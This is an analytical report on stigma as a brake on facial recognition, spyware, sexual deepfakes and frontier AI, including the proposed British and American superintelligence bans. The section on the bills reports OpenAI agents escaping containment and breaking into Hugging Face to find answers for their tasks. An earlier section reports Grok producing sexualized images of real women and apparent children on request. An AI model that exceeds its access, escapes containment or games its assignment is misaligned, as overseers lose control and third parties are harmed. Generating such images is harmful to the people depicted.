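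Fear of immigration enforcement has since brought the campaign new supporters, and the campaign has spread to cameras that read licence plates. In October 2026 the city councils of Tempe, Arizona, and Bloomington, Indiana, voted to ban these cameras. San Diego's council unanimously withdrew its approval in November, five months after a majority had voted to keep them. KPBS's *City Council withdraws SDPD's Flock authorization, but cameras remain* (2026) attributes the reversal to news that police had used the cameras to track one of their own officers and a victim of domestic violence. At the same meeting, the council renewed its approval of dozens of other surveillance technologies. The state police and the university's police can keep their own cameras in Bloomington, according to Indiana Public Media's *Bloomington City Council nixes automated license plate readers* (2026).

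City bans do not bind national governments, which have expanded their use of facial recognition. In 2025 US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) gave its agents a phone app, Mobile Fortify, that identifies people from a picture taken in the street. Illinois and Chicago sued in January 2026 and put the number of scans at more than 100,000. That month the British government announced that it would increase the number of police vans with live facial recognition from 10 to 50.

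The EU has restricted face recognition more than the United States has, but it still allows much of it. Since February 2025, its AI Act has prohibited companies from building face databases by indiscriminately copying pictures from the internet, as Clearview did. It also prohibits police from using face recognition to identify people in public places in real time, except to find certain victims, prevent an imminent attack or locate suspects in serious crimes. Police may still use it to search recorded footage if they follow stricter rules.

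The stigma has therefore had clear local effects but has not reduced police use overall. Part of the problem is that campaigners objected to the software's errors, and the best programs have become much more accurate since 2019. A police chief can now say that the software no longer has the fault that made it disgraceful. Campaigners against autonomous weapons face the same difficulty. Greater accuracy does not weaken the objection to mass surveillance, since a more accurate system is better at following people who have done nothing wrong.

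### How spyware became a scandal

NSO Group, an Israeli company, makes Pegasus, spyware that can copy a phone's contents and switch on its microphone without the owner's knowledge. NSO says it sells only to governments it has vetted, for use against terrorists and serious criminals. In July 2021 a group of newspapers published evidence that NSO's customers had also chosen journalists, activists and politicians as targets.

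In November 2021 the US Commerce Department put NSO and a smaller Israeli company, Candiru, on its Entity List. As Techdirt's *Israeli Malware Merchants NSO Group, Candiru Added To Commerce Department Export Blacklist* (2021) explains, applications to supply them with American technology now face a "presumption of denial". In March 2023 President Biden ordered federal agencies not to buy commercial spyware that posed a significant security risk to the United States or that foreign governments might misuse.

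Moral disgust was only one reason for these measures. Another was that foreign governments had used spyware on the phones of American officials, as KUNR's *What we know about how the U.S. government uses spyware* (2026) notes. The order reflected both concerns, and it let agencies buy from a company that seemed safe.

Other governments made a similar distinction. In February 2024 Britain and France began the Pall Mall Process, a series of talks on commercial hacking tools, and in April 2025 more than twenty governments endorsed a voluntary code of practice. The code accepts that states may use the tools lawfully and asks them to supervise their agencies and choose suppliers carefully. Israel, where several leading suppliers were founded, did not join.

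### NSO in court and under new owners

WhatsApp sued NSO in 2019 after NSO's customers used Pegasus to attack about 1,400 WhatsApp users. In May 2025 a jury awarded WhatsApp $167 million in punitive damages. *NSO Ordered to Stop Hacking WhatsApp, but Damages Cut to $4 Million* (Kovacs, 2025) reports that the judge found this excessive and cut it to $4 million, but permanently barred NSO from targeting WhatsApp users. NSO has appealed.

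In June 2026 Meta asked the court to hold NSO in contempt, alleging that NSO had again sent malicious links to WhatsApp users. According to Mint's *WhatsApp accuses Israeli spyware NSO Group's Pegasus of targeting users again*, fewer than ten people were targeted, most of them in Jordan and Lebanon. Judge Hamilton refused the request in October because the evidence was not clear and convincing. *Judge denies WhatsApp's bid to hold spyware maker in contempt* (Smalley, 2026) explains that Meta had withheld details of how it traced the accounts because it feared they would help spyware makers avoid detection. A company that has won in court may still be unable to prove a later violation without revealing its methods.

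NSO's business suffered heavily. Its owners had valued it at about $1 billion in 2019, but it lost money for years after the blacklisting and could not carry roughly $500 million of debt. Calcalist's *NSO to be acquired by U.S. investors* reports that it had recovered to about break-even when a group led by Robert Simonds, a Hollywood producer, agreed in October 2025 to buy control for tens of millions of dollars.

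NSO's new owners set out to make the company respectable in Washington. They appointed David Friedman, President Trump's former bankruptcy lawyer and ambassador to Israel, as chairman. *Will NSO's US Lobbying Pay Off Under Trump?* (Panagiotopoulos, 2026) reports that Friedman hopes to recruit American police forces as customers, and that NSO spent at least $7.6 million on lobbying between 2020 and 2024. NSO was still on the Entity List in mid-2026.

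NSO Group's Pegasus spyware continues to embarrass former customers. In December 2026 Polish prosecutors announced charges against nine people over the previous government's use of it. Prime Minister Donald Tusk, himself a target, claimed that NSO "had full access" to what Polish agencies collected (Starks (2026), in *Polish prime minister Donald Tusk alleges NSO Group access to eavesdropping*). NSO did not comment, but it has previously insisted that only its customers can see the data. The officials who ordered the surveillance presumably did not expect their opponents to investigate it, and the case may make other officials more careful.

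### Did stigma shrink the spyware market or move it?

Much of the business seems to have moved to Paragon Solutions, whose founders include the former Israeli prime minister Ehud Barak. Paragon sells Graphite, which has much the same function as Pegasus. It has presented itself from the start as the ethical supplier and says it serves only liberal democracies. An American private equity firm bought Paragon in late 2024 for $900 million and merged it with REDLattice, a Virginia company.

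Globes' *Cyberattack co Paragon agrees SPAC merger at $1.25b valuation* reports that Paragon had revenue of more than $200 million over the past year and calls it the largest Israeli company in the field. Paragon alone now earns nearly as much as NSO did in 2020, just before its disgrace, when NSO's revenue was around $240 million. REDLattice has more than 100 government customers in 23 countries and expects to list on Nasdaq around the end of 2026, according to CNA's *Defense tech firm REDLattice strikes SPAC deal to go public in US*.

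In early 2025 WhatsApp announced that Paragon's spyware, Graphite, had targeted about 90 WhatsApp users, and researchers confirmed infections on the phones of journalists and activists in Italy. Paragon stopped serving its Italian customers, but its revenue still grew.

The American government has also relaxed its position on spyware. ICE signed a $2 million contract with Paragon in 2024, and the Biden administration suspended it within weeks. The Trump administration revived the contract in August 2025 and closed it the following January. But in April 2026, ICE's acting director confirmed that he had approved the use of spyware, without naming the product. The administration also lifted sanctions on three people connected with Predator, another notorious program.

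Nobody has reliable figures for the whole spyware market, partly because many of the companies are private and change their names. *Mythical Beasts and where to find them* (Messieh, 2024) mapped 435 entities involved in the market across 42 countries. British officials estimated in April 2026 that about 100 countries had access to commercial hacking tools, which is hard to reconcile with a shrinking market.

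Stigma changed which companies could profit. It wiped out most of NSO's value and ruined Candiru, which an American company bought for $30 million in 2025. It also gave Paragon a reason to refuse to sell to dictators, and Paragon's decision to leave Italy suggests that it feared losses like NSO's. A government with a poor reputation may now have to use a less capable supplier. But a democracy can still buy an equally powerful product from a more reputable company, and the Italian case shows that democracies misuse these products too.

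NSO's co-founder, Shalev Hulio, also escaped the company's disgrace. He now runs Dream, an AI company that sells cyber defence to governments and was valued at $3 billion earlier in 2026 (TechRadar's *‘You want to control your own AI’*).

### Sexual deepfakes, from DeepNude to Grok

In June 2019 an anonymous programmer released DeepNude, an app that turned a photograph of a clothed woman into a fake nude. After a journalist wrote about it, he withdrew it within days, saying the world was not ready. Copies soon circulated, and dozens of websites later offered the same service. In 2025 the publication *Indicator* examined 85 of them and estimated that together they earned at most $36 million a year.

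Many victims were schoolgirls whose classmates had used such tools. Two of them, Elliston Berry of Texas and Francesca Mani of New Jersey, lobbied for the Take It Down Act, which makes it a federal crime to publish real or AI-generated intimate images of identifiable people without their consent. The Senate passed it unanimously and the House by 409 to 2, and President Trump signed it in May 2025. Since May 2026 the act has also required platforms to remove such images within 48 hours of a valid request. Civil liberties groups warned that people would use false complaints to remove lawful material, but they did not defend the images.

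The biggest scandal involved a mainstream product, the chatbot Grok, made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In late December 2025, users of the social network X began asking Grok to undress women and girls in photographs that others had posted. Grok often complied and published the results on X. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated from a sample that Grok produced about three million sexualized images in eleven days, including about 23,000 that appeared to show children.

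Governments reacted within weeks. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, and regulators in Britain, California and the EU opened investigations. On 9 January X restricted image generation to paying subscribers, which the British government called insulting to victims. Less than a week later, X announced that Grok would no longer edit pictures of real people to put them in revealing clothes. Journalists still obtained such images in February, so the restrictions did not fully work at first.

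European legislators were already revising the AI Act, and they added a ban on AI systems that generate child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people without their consent. The change became law in July 2026 and has applied since 2 December, less than a year after the scandal began. The Act's limits on facial recognition began to apply almost four years after they were proposed.

### Why agreement came so quickly

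The victims of sexual deepfakes are easy to identify and can speak for themselves. A woman who finds a fake nude of herself knows that someone has wronged her, whereas most people whose faces a police camera scans never find out. Some legislators were targets themselves, and others had daughters who could be. Campaigners could also build on existing laws against child abuse and "revenge porn", so they did not have to persuade anyone of a new moral principle.

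Commercial interests were a small obstacle to stigmatizing nudify software. The business was tiny compared with the legitimate market for AI images, even if *Indicator*'s estimate is several times too low, and no respectable company wanted to defend it. xAI could disable the feature and keep nearly all its revenue. It announced a $20 billion investment round on 6 January 2026, in the middle of the scandal, so the scandal apparently did not deter investors from backing the company as a whole.

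Lawmakers could also define the offence without condemning the technology. The same software that makes a fake nude of a stranger can remove a lamp post from a holiday photograph, and the laws depend on what the picture shows and whether the person in it consented. The legitimate trade can continue, as it does with phosgene under the Chemical Weapons Convention.

Quick agreement to condemn AI-generated child abuse material has not made it rare. The Internet Watch Foundation, a British charity that finds and removes child abuse material, identified 3,440 AI-generated videos of it in 2025, compared with 13 the year before. Part of the increase reflects better video software, but it happened even though this is the most stigmatized and heavily punished use of AI. Offenders can run freely available models on their own computers, where no company can refuse their requests. Stigma has had much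 more influence on companies that stand to lose from it than on these offenders.

### Which features predict lasting restraint?

| | Police facial recognition | Commercial spyware | Sexual deepfake tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main customers | Police and immigration agencies | Police and intelligence services | Private individuals |
| Public case for the use | Solving crimes | Stopping terrorists and traffickers | Almost none |
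| Companies that gave it up | Large firms with other products | Few, though Paragon left Italy | xAI, under pressure |
| Position in late 2026 | Growing, with scattered local bans | Spreading through new suppliers | Illegal in many countries, still easy to find |

The effect of stigma seems to depend most on who buys the technology. Governments buy facial recognition and spyware and also write the rules, so they have tended to condemn other people's misuse while keeping the tools for themselves. No government agency needs nudify tools. Named victims helped the campaigns in all three cases, but with facial recognition and spyware they were usually not enough to outweigh a government's own demand.

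The effect also depends on whether the companies that withdraw control much of the supply or distribution. The withdrawals by IBM, Amazon and Microsoft attracted much attention but removed little of the supply. Restraint by a few large platforms does more against deepfakes, because deepfakes spread through social networks, app stores and search engines that can refuse to carry them. In May 2025 MrDeepFakes, the largest website for pornographic deepfakes, closed permanently after a service provider stopped serving it.

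Three cases are too few to establish a rule, and the European prohibition on deepfake tools is too new to count as lasting. However, unlike the early case against facial recognition, the objection to these tools will not weaken as the software improves, because a more convincing fake does more harm to the person in it.

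## What exactly do campaigners want to stigmatize in frontier AI?

Some campaigners against frontier AI condemn the whole field, while others condemn the largest models, the companies that build them or the people who work there. Since 2025 the most prominent campaigns have concentrated on superintelligence and promised to leave other AI alone. In September 2026, legislators in Britain and the United States introduced bills to ban superintelligence. Neither bill is close to becoming law, and both would also restrict work on the kind of models people already use.

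### Miller's case for a moral backlash

Geoffrey Miller, an evolutionary psychologist at the University of New Mexico, argued in 2023 that stigma could slow AI more than regulation would. He thought forecasters paid too much attention to how hard advanced AI is to build and too little to whether society would keep providing what its builders need. Because people tend to treat harmful things as evil, he expected much of the public to see AI research itself as evil if AI took enough jobs, helped terrorists or produced degrading pornography.

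Such a backlash could first deprive AI companies of talent. AI researchers are used to high status, and many could earn good salaries in computer games or cybersecurity instead. Investors who already avoid tobacco and weapons might avoid AI too. Miller also expected disgust to spread by association, so a small AI division could taint a large parent company, and banks, lawyers and even landlords might refuse to deal with AI developers. Governments would then find it easier to pass laws against AI, much as they banned human cloning after the public turned against it in the 1990s.

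In 2023 Miller forecast this backlash without taking a position on whether it would be good. He has since argued for stigma, but only against people trying to build superhuman systems. The backlash he first described would also have stigmatized engineers who improve the software in hospital scanners.

Talent is probably the most vulnerable of the resources Miller listed, because a skilled researcher is harder to replace than a shareholder. But stigma may drive out an AI company's most conscientious staff and leave it with those who care least about the danger. Miller observed that researchers in controversial fields tend to be thick-skinned, partly because such fields attract people who can bear disapproval.

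In online discussions of Miller's idea, critics objected that the stigma would have to be almost universal. A smoker who quits is healthier even if other people go on smoking. But if superintelligence is as dangerous as Miller fears, one developer could cause the harm even if all the others stopped, perhaps in a country where AI research was still prestigious. Miller expected the backlash to be global. He was also predicting delay, which would not require near-universal stigma, because a field that loses half its researchers will probably move more slowly.

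### What each target would condemn

The broadest target is AI in general, roughly what Miller described in 2023. It includes spam filters, translation apps and software that helps radiologists read scans. A stigma needs what Goffman called an "audience of normals", people who don't carry the stigma themselves, and few people in rich countries could belong to one if using AI were itself disgraceful.

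A campaign could instead condemn only frontier models. In March 2023, an open letter asked AI companies to pause for at least six months the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4, which was then OpenAI's best model. The letter didn't condemn any product already on sale, but a pause would have delayed the next version of every leading chatbot. Today, even someone who uses a free chatbot to write a cover letter is probably using a model more capable than GPT-4.

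The Office of Senator Bernie Sanders (2026) quoted that letter in a draft bill aimed instead at the construction of new AI data centres. Data centres are easy to oppose because they have a fixed location and neighbours. Landes, in *Congresswoman Calls for AI Superintelligence Ban*, reports that about 45 local measures on data centres appeared on American ballots in November 2026, and that about 33 restrictive ones passed. But the voters worried mainly about electricity bills, noise and strain on infrastructure. An AI data centre can also run a hospital's software as easily as train a frontier model.

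Other campaigners object to a practice, above all the use of AI to build better AI. Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, wants to halt "the capacity for AI to develop new AI instead of humans", according to the release in Orlando Advocate's *Sanders, Casar Introduce Legislation to Create New Federal Agency*. A broad stigma would extend to the coding assistants that programmers at AI companies use every day. A narrower one would apply only when the AI chose the research and nobody had approved its plans.

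Senator Bernie Sanders often attacks AI companies and their owners, whom he called "AI oligarchs" in his office's *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*. A disgraced company can lose customers for all its products, so a stigma on Google would extend to its maps and email.

In October 2026 Sanders also condemned the beliefs of individual AI leaders in a column for *The Atlantic*. According to Інше ТВ's *Злиття з машинами вже триває* (2026), he traced their plans to transhumanism, the belief that technology should take people beyond human nature. He quoted OpenAI head Sam Altman, who wrote in 2017 that humans would be the first species to design its own descendants. Sanders also cited figures showing that 74 percent of Americans distrust the leaders of AI companies and 73 percent fear that AI could threaten human survival.

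A stigma on everyone who works for these leaders would hurt some of Sanders's supporters. The Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026) names OpenAI safety researcher Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe and Google DeepMind software engineer Swante Scholz as supporters of a ban. If their friends shunned them because of their employers, they might resign, and the companies would lose critics who understand the work.

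### Condemning only superintelligence

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that had also published the 2023 letter, released a statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence. The prohibition would last until there was both "broad scientific consensus that it will be done safely and controllably" and "strong public buy-in". Someone who hopes that superintelligence will cure diseases could sign it. But under the second condition, proof of safety would not end the prohibition if most people still opposed the project.

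ControlAI, a British campaign group, says that other AI could continue under a ban on superintelligence. In LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025), Labour MP Alex Sobel similarly argued for steering companies away from "uncontrollable superintelligence" while using AI for economic growth. This distinction resembles the bargain that let chemical companies keep their products, and it means a minister can condemn superintelligence without being embarrassed that her own department uses a chatbot.

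But campaigners do not control what "superintelligence" means. Roll Call's *AI ‘superintelligence’ ban proposed by Casar, Sanders* (2026) reports that President Trump told the United Nations in September 2026 that he would call AI "superintelligence" because "artificial" makes it sound fake. He also said that whoever wins superintelligence wins, treating it as a prize, much as de Gaulle treated the bomb. If the public starts to use "superintelligence" for all AI, as Trump does, campaigners will lose the distinction their strategy depends on.

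### The British bill

ControlAI drafted the Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill with the parliamentary lawyer Daniel Greenberg and published it on 7 September 2026. Sobel introduced it as a private member's bill, meaning it did not come from the government. Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI* notes that such bills very rarely become law. Figueiredo (2026) reports in *UK govt won't back ban on superintelligent AI* that the government will not support this one, although it is considering narrower measures on national security risks.

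The definition in ControlAI's *Artificial Superintelligence Security Bill* covers an AI system that could seriously damage British security through its "capabilities to neutralise, displace, circumvent, subvert, or render ineffective" the armed forces, the government, the intelligence services or the police. It does not mention the system's intelligence.

A ban might be too late by the time such a system existed, so the draft also restricts what it calls precursors. Four are skills: breaking into computer systems, manipulating people into seriously harmful acts, acquiring money, and developing dangerous technology. A skill counts only if the AI system can use it without meaningful human direction. The draft also prohibits automated AI research in which the AI shapes aims or methods that no person has approved in advance. Major suppliers of computing power for AI would have to record who used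 it, how much and, where known, for what purpose.

Some ordinary products could fall under these rules. The money skill includes running a business independently and earning enough to pay for services or staff. The technology skill includes independently designing vehicles or robots that can cause physical harm. A carmaker's AI engineering assistant might therefore have a precursor skill if it became good enough to design cars on its own.

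Under the draft, anyone who deliberately made a material improvement in a precursor skill could go to prison for life. A company could be fined £18 million or 10 percent of its worldwide turnover, whichever was greater, and the court would normally have to order the models involved to be destroyed. Intending the work to produce benefits would be no defence. The general purpose criterion in the chemical treaty is almost the reverse, because it allows a peaceful purpose to make a toxic chemical legal.

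### The American bill

Sanders and Casar announced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act on 3 September 2026 and introduced it about three weeks later. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause work on advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules. According to The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban*, the House version generally counts a system as advanced if its training took at least 10²⁵ computing operations. During the pause, nobody could train, modify or fine-tune such a system, or release one that wasn't already public. Fine-tuning means further training on a smaller set of examples, so a law firm that adapts a large model to its own documents might have to stop.

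The bill also bans systems with "superintelligence precursor characteristics". Roll Call says these include the ability to deceive humans, modify the system's own functions, and help design nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. Casar said the bill would not pause all AI and spoke hopefully of medical breakthroughs.

Under the proposed ban on superintelligence, individuals could face up to 20 years in prison and companies a "corporate death penalty". The sponsors compare this with the punishment for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons, which is the kind of grafting earlier campaigners used. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* describes the aim as making superintelligence "as radioactive as enriched uranium". The uranium comparison helps the campaign less than it seems to, because enriched uranium also fuels power stations and governments trade it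 legally.

Both versions of the bill were still in committee after the November midterm elections, in which Democrats won both chambers of Congress, according to Landes. Unfinished bills lapse when a Congress ends. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* reports that Sanders intends to reintroduce his bill when the new Congress meets in January. Yassamin Ansari, one of the original House sponsors, wants Democrats to prioritize it from the first day. Trump opposes this kind of regulation and could veto it. Even some campaigners are hesitant. The head of the Alliance for Secure AI, an advocacy group, praised the sponsors but called for "a more measured approach".

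### Would a ban cover GPT-6 Astra?

These bills define superintelligence in very different ways. A 2025 bill by Senator Josh Hawley, a Missouri Republican, offers another definition and would have the government assess advanced systems for signs of superintelligence. Legisletter's *S. 2938* summarises what the assessors would look for.

| Proposal | What counts as superintelligence, or a sign of it |
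|---|---|
| Hawley, September 2025 | A system that works autonomously for long periods, matches or exceeds human cognition in most domains, and might modify itself to escape control |
| Sanders and Casar, 3 September 2026 | A system that matches or exceeds humans in a broad range of domains or tasks, or could disempower humanity |
| Sanders and Casar, 23 September 2026 | A system that exceeds humans in most domains, or could destroy or disempower humanity |
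| ControlAI's draft for Britain | A system that could seriously damage national security by overcoming or evading the state |

Sanders and Casar made important changes to their proposed ban in September. In their one-page summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, they first proposed to ban systems that "match or exceed" human performance across "a broad range of domains or tasks", and any system that someone could easily modify to reach that level. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) reports that on the same day, OpenAI's president said the company's new model, GPT-6 Astra, could qualify as artificial general intelligence, which usually means AI that roughly equals humans at most mental work.

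If he was right, Astra already met the first definition. Even if he was exaggerating, a prosecutor would have a reasonable case that it did. Models like Astra can write software, translate between many languages, solve difficult mathematical problems and answer questions about law and medicine. That is a broad range of tasks, and the first definition only requires a model to match human performance.

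By 23 September the sponsors required a system to exceed humans across "most domains". OpenAI could more plausibly deny that Astra does so, but the answer would depend on how a regulator listed the domains. Suppose a model beats most people in 90 of 100 exam subjects but can do only 20 of 100 office jobs better than the people who hold them. It is superintelligent by the first list but not the second. The sponsors also did not specify in their release whether the model must beat an average person or the best expert.

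The other part of the American definition, the ability to disempower humanity, avoids this problem but is harder to test. Nobody can safely let a model try to overthrow a government, so evaluators would have to judge from smaller experiments.

An incident in July 2026 shows how the British draft might apply. During a safety exercise, more than a thousand OpenAI agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks on their own, escaped containment and broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, to look for answers that would help them complete their assignment. Hugging Face is not part of the British state, so the agents would not clearly count as superintelligence. But they gained unauthorised access to a computer system without human direction, which is the first skill on ControlAI's list of precursors. A British company that deliberately trained a better version of these agents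 would risk prosecution, even if it wanted the model to find security holes for engineers to repair.

### Is superintelligence a separable target?

Developers train a large general model in two broad stages. They first train it to predict the next fragment of text in a vast collection of writing and code. They then give it tasks, such as mathematical problems and programming exercises, and adjust it to favour the methods that succeed. Both stages improve many abilities at once. For example, a model that has learned to find mistakes in a payroll program has also learned much of what it needs to find security holes. The same chips, data and training runs that produce an office assistant could therefore also lead to superintelligence, if this method can produce it at all.

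ControlAI's draft would therefore require the British government to make rules for other abilities that could produce "transferable gains" in a precursor skill because they depend on the same techniques or knowledge. Such rules could cover much of ordinary AI research, although the draft also requires the burden on developers to be proportionate to the risk.

Campaigners can more easily exempt specialised systems. AlphaFold, a Google DeepMind system, predicts the shapes of proteins far better than any person can, and it cannot plan a cyberattack. But the products that most people now call AI are general models.

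To make a weapon, a plastics company would have to decide to divert its phosgene. It can improve its plastics for decades without getting closer to one, but an AI company may approach superintelligence just by continuing to improve a general model. Monsanto could give up sterile seeds and keep improving its crops, whereas giving up superintelligence would require OpenAI to stop improving its main product at some point, and nobody knows where that point is.

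Legislators can state a threshold in advance if it measures what goes into a model, such as the number of operations used to train it. A common rule of thumb estimates training operations as 6 × parameters × tokens, where parameters are the numbers that training adjusts and tokens are fragments of text. Training a model with 100 billion parameters on 17 trillion tokens would take 6 × 10¹¹ × 1.7 × 10¹³ operations, or about 10²⁵, which is the threshold in the House bill.

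Outside estimates put GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, at about twice that amount. The threshold therefore identifies large models but not superintelligent ones. It could also miss a dangerous model trained more efficiently, although the new department would adjust the figure every year. A threshold based on ability would be closer to what campaigners fear, but regulators could check it only after the model was trained. This is a good reason to restrict precursors, but current models already have some.

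The remaining possibility is to judge by purpose. This is easy at the moment because some companies advertise their purpose, so campaigners can shame them for it without inspecting anything. Meta set up Meta Superintelligence Labs in 2025, and Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, named his next company Safe Superintelligence. But a company can drop the word "superintelligence" and go on training, much as the Pentagon renamed the Claymore. Outsiders can see the size of a data centre but not what a company is training its models to do there. The ban on blinding lasers also depends on hidden intentions. ControlAI would address this by letting inspectors enter premises, read records and test the models.

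Campaigners can therefore distinguish superintelligence from ordinary frontier models clearly enough to ask companies and governments to disown it as a goal. That distinction is much harder to maintain in a law that has to stop anyone from building superintelligence, because the law must at some point restrict ordinary frontier models.

### What critics say about a ban

Some critics doubt that a technology can be banned before it exists. In January 2026 a British minister, Baroness Lloyd, told the House of Lords that people still disagreed about how to define superintelligence and whether it was achievable, according to Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026). Campaigners can reply that governments outlawed blinding laser weapons before any army fielded them, and that many countries prohibited human cloning before anyone had done it. These precedents answer the objection that the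 technology doesn't exist yet, but they help less with defining it, because a doctor who implants a cloned embryo knows what he is doing, whereas an AI developer may not know what a model can do until he has trained it.

Another objection is that a ban would deprive people of the benefits of superintelligence, such as new medicines. Casar's reply that other AI would continue is convincing for systems like AlphaFold, but not for discoveries that only a far more capable general system could make. The 2025 statement answers the objection better than the American bill, since it would postpone those benefits until both its conditions were met. The bill's ban would be permanent unless Congress passed another act to lift it. TechRadar contrasts this ban with OpenAI's idea of gradually raising limits on intelligence as safety techniques improve, which would not necessarily give the public a say.

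Critics also say that the image of superintelligence comes from science fiction, or that talk of doom is hype. Miller sees the fiction as an advantage because most people have already seen dangerous machines in films and need little persuading. But similar images may have made "killer robots" easier to dismiss. Campaigners now rely more on real events. When Sanders and Casar announced their bill, they emphasised that OpenAI had taken nearly two weeks to discover what its agents had done to Hugging Face.

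That incident makes it harder to dismiss loss of control as fiction. However, the agents were not superintelligent, so it is better evidence for restricting current frontier models than for the claim that superintelligence is near. The narrow campaign says it would leave those current models alone.

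## Can stigma outweigh the money and state interest behind frontier AI?

Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November 2026 after the largest initial public offering in history, as CBS News reported in *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). In a poll about two weeks earlier, two-thirds of American voters said AI would do society more harm than good. Public disapproval has helped stop many data centres and embarrassed some of the industry's political donors. But revenue has kept growing, and no leading developer has stopped building more capable models.

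### The money at stake

Anthropic's revenue rose from $2.5 billion in the first nine months of 2025 to $33.2 billion in the same months of 2026, according to *Anthropic makes historic $2T debut on Wall Street* (Moran, 2026). Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* (2026) gives $11.56 billion for the second quarter and $16.96 billion for the third. At its third-quarter rate, Anthropic sells as much in seven months as the tobacco company Philip Morris International did in all of 2024. OpenAI is not listed, so less is known about its revenue. Axios reported in September, citing unnamed sources, that its recurring revenue was close to $70 billion a year.

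The companies that own the largest data centres spend far more than this. Tom's Hardware's *Local opposition blocked 45 data center projects worth $68 billion* (2026) puts their expected capital spending for 2026 at $745 billion. Anthropic rents most of its computing power. By the end of September it had committed to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, with $69.8 billion due within a year, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026).

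OpenAI said in October 2025 that 800 million people used ChatGPT every week. The Federal Reserve Bank of Minneapolis reported in August 2026 that the share of American firms using AI had risen from 18 to 22 percent in eight months. AI use is more common among large companies. *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports that more than half of the Fortune 500 each brought Anthropic at least $100,000 in the year to September.

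### Who would lose from restraint?

Amazon and Google each own more than $100 billion of Anthropic. Six of Anthropic's suppliers and partners, including the chip makers Nvidia and AMD, bought another $26 billion of shares alongside the public offering. Anthropic also set aside up to 20 percent of the offering for members of the public, as Revell notes in *Anthropic begins trading on Nasdaq in record-breaking IPO* (2026).

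Many people could soon own Anthropic shares without having chosen them. The company could become eligible for the Nasdaq-100, a share index, after 15 days of trading. If it joined, funds that track the index would have to buy its shares, including on behalf of pension savers. Avoiding AI would also be harder than avoiding nuclear weapons. The Dutch pension fund ABP gave up a few companies when it sold its shares in makers of nuclear weapons. A fund that avoided AI entirely would have to sell Nvidia, Microsoft, Amazon and Google too, and would miss much of any further rise in the American market.

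Customers would have to find other ways to do work they now give to AI, and AI companies' employees would lose jobs and the value of their shares. Governments would lose tax revenue and what many officials regard as a military advantage.

These losses depend on what campaigners condemn. A ban on superintelligence alone would take little from today's customers but a great deal from investors. The offer price valued Anthropic at about $1.5 trillion, counting shares promised to employees, or more than 40 times its revenue over the previous year. It makes sense for investors to pay that much only if they expect enormous growth. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the blogger thezvi concludes from the prospectus that the company's core plan is to use AI to build better AI, and that it expects to lose to its rivals otherwise. Campaigners against superintelligence particularly want to stop this practice.

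### The race between states

Leading in AI brings a country prestige, and opponents of limits in the United States often argue that China will build superintelligence if America does not. Common Dreams quotes Leo McKee-Reid, who runs an AI safety start-up, replying that China also worries about the danger and that it is too early to give up on an international agreement.

In *The Tragedy of Productivity*, a preliminary working paper, Dasdan (2025) uses game theory to explain the AI race. A developer that continues wins the market if its rivals stop, and one that stops loses its customers if they continue. Each therefore does better by continuing whatever the others do, although all might be better off if everyone stopped. Stigma could change this only if the disgrace of continuing outweighed what a developer gained by it.

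Dasdan argues that AI is harder to restrain than nuclear, biological or chemical weapons were. Like Vaynman and Volpe, Dasdan stresses dual use and the difficulty of verification, but adds that AI has no substitute and that economic and military motives both favor developing it. Dasdan also lists low barriers to entry, which is doubtful for the most capable models because few companies could take on commitments like Anthropic's. The verification argument is stronger, since campaigners cannot shame a government for a project they do not know about.

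The American government has refused to slow AI down. President Trump promised in September 2026 never to "stifle" it, according to the Associated Press. On 29 September he and the heads of six companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. It provides for internal controls and outside auditors, but it is voluntary and no court can enforce it. The companies give up little by signing, and the accord may make them look responsible and therefore harder to stigmatize.

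The same government did try to taint one AI company. In February 2026, during a dispute over military use of Anthropic's models, the president ordered federal agencies to stop using them and the Defense Department labelled the company a supply-chain risk to national security. Reuters' *Anthropic warns govt actions could hurt revenue, customer relationships* (2026) adds that in June the Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models, and the company switched them off for every customer until the department lifted the restrictions.

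The label did not stop Anthropic's growth. Revenue more than doubled from the first quarter to the second. It might have grown faster without the label, though some customers may have admired the company's position in the dispute. The export order had a much more immediate effect because it took products off the market.

### What the industry spent on politics

AI companies lobby the government directly. In federal disclosures, Meta reported spending about $24 million on lobbying in 2024. OpenAI reported $1.76 million, nearly seven times as much as the year before.

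Much larger sums went into the 2026 elections through super PACs, political committees that may spend without limit if they do not coordinate with candidates. Leading the Future, which wants light regulation set by Congress rather than the states, raised $125 million from donors including OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz, according to Scripps News' *AI interest groups pour tens of millions of dollars into 2026 election* (2026). Meta set up its own super PAC, partly to oppose state AI rules, as Gold (2025) reported in *Pro-AI super PAC launches first candidate ads*.

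Leading the Future spent $8 million against its main target, Alex Bores, who had written New York's AI law and was running for Congress. Public First, a rival network that supports stricter regulation, spent $15 million to support him, but he lost his primary in June. The side that spent less won, so AI spending alone cannot explain the result.

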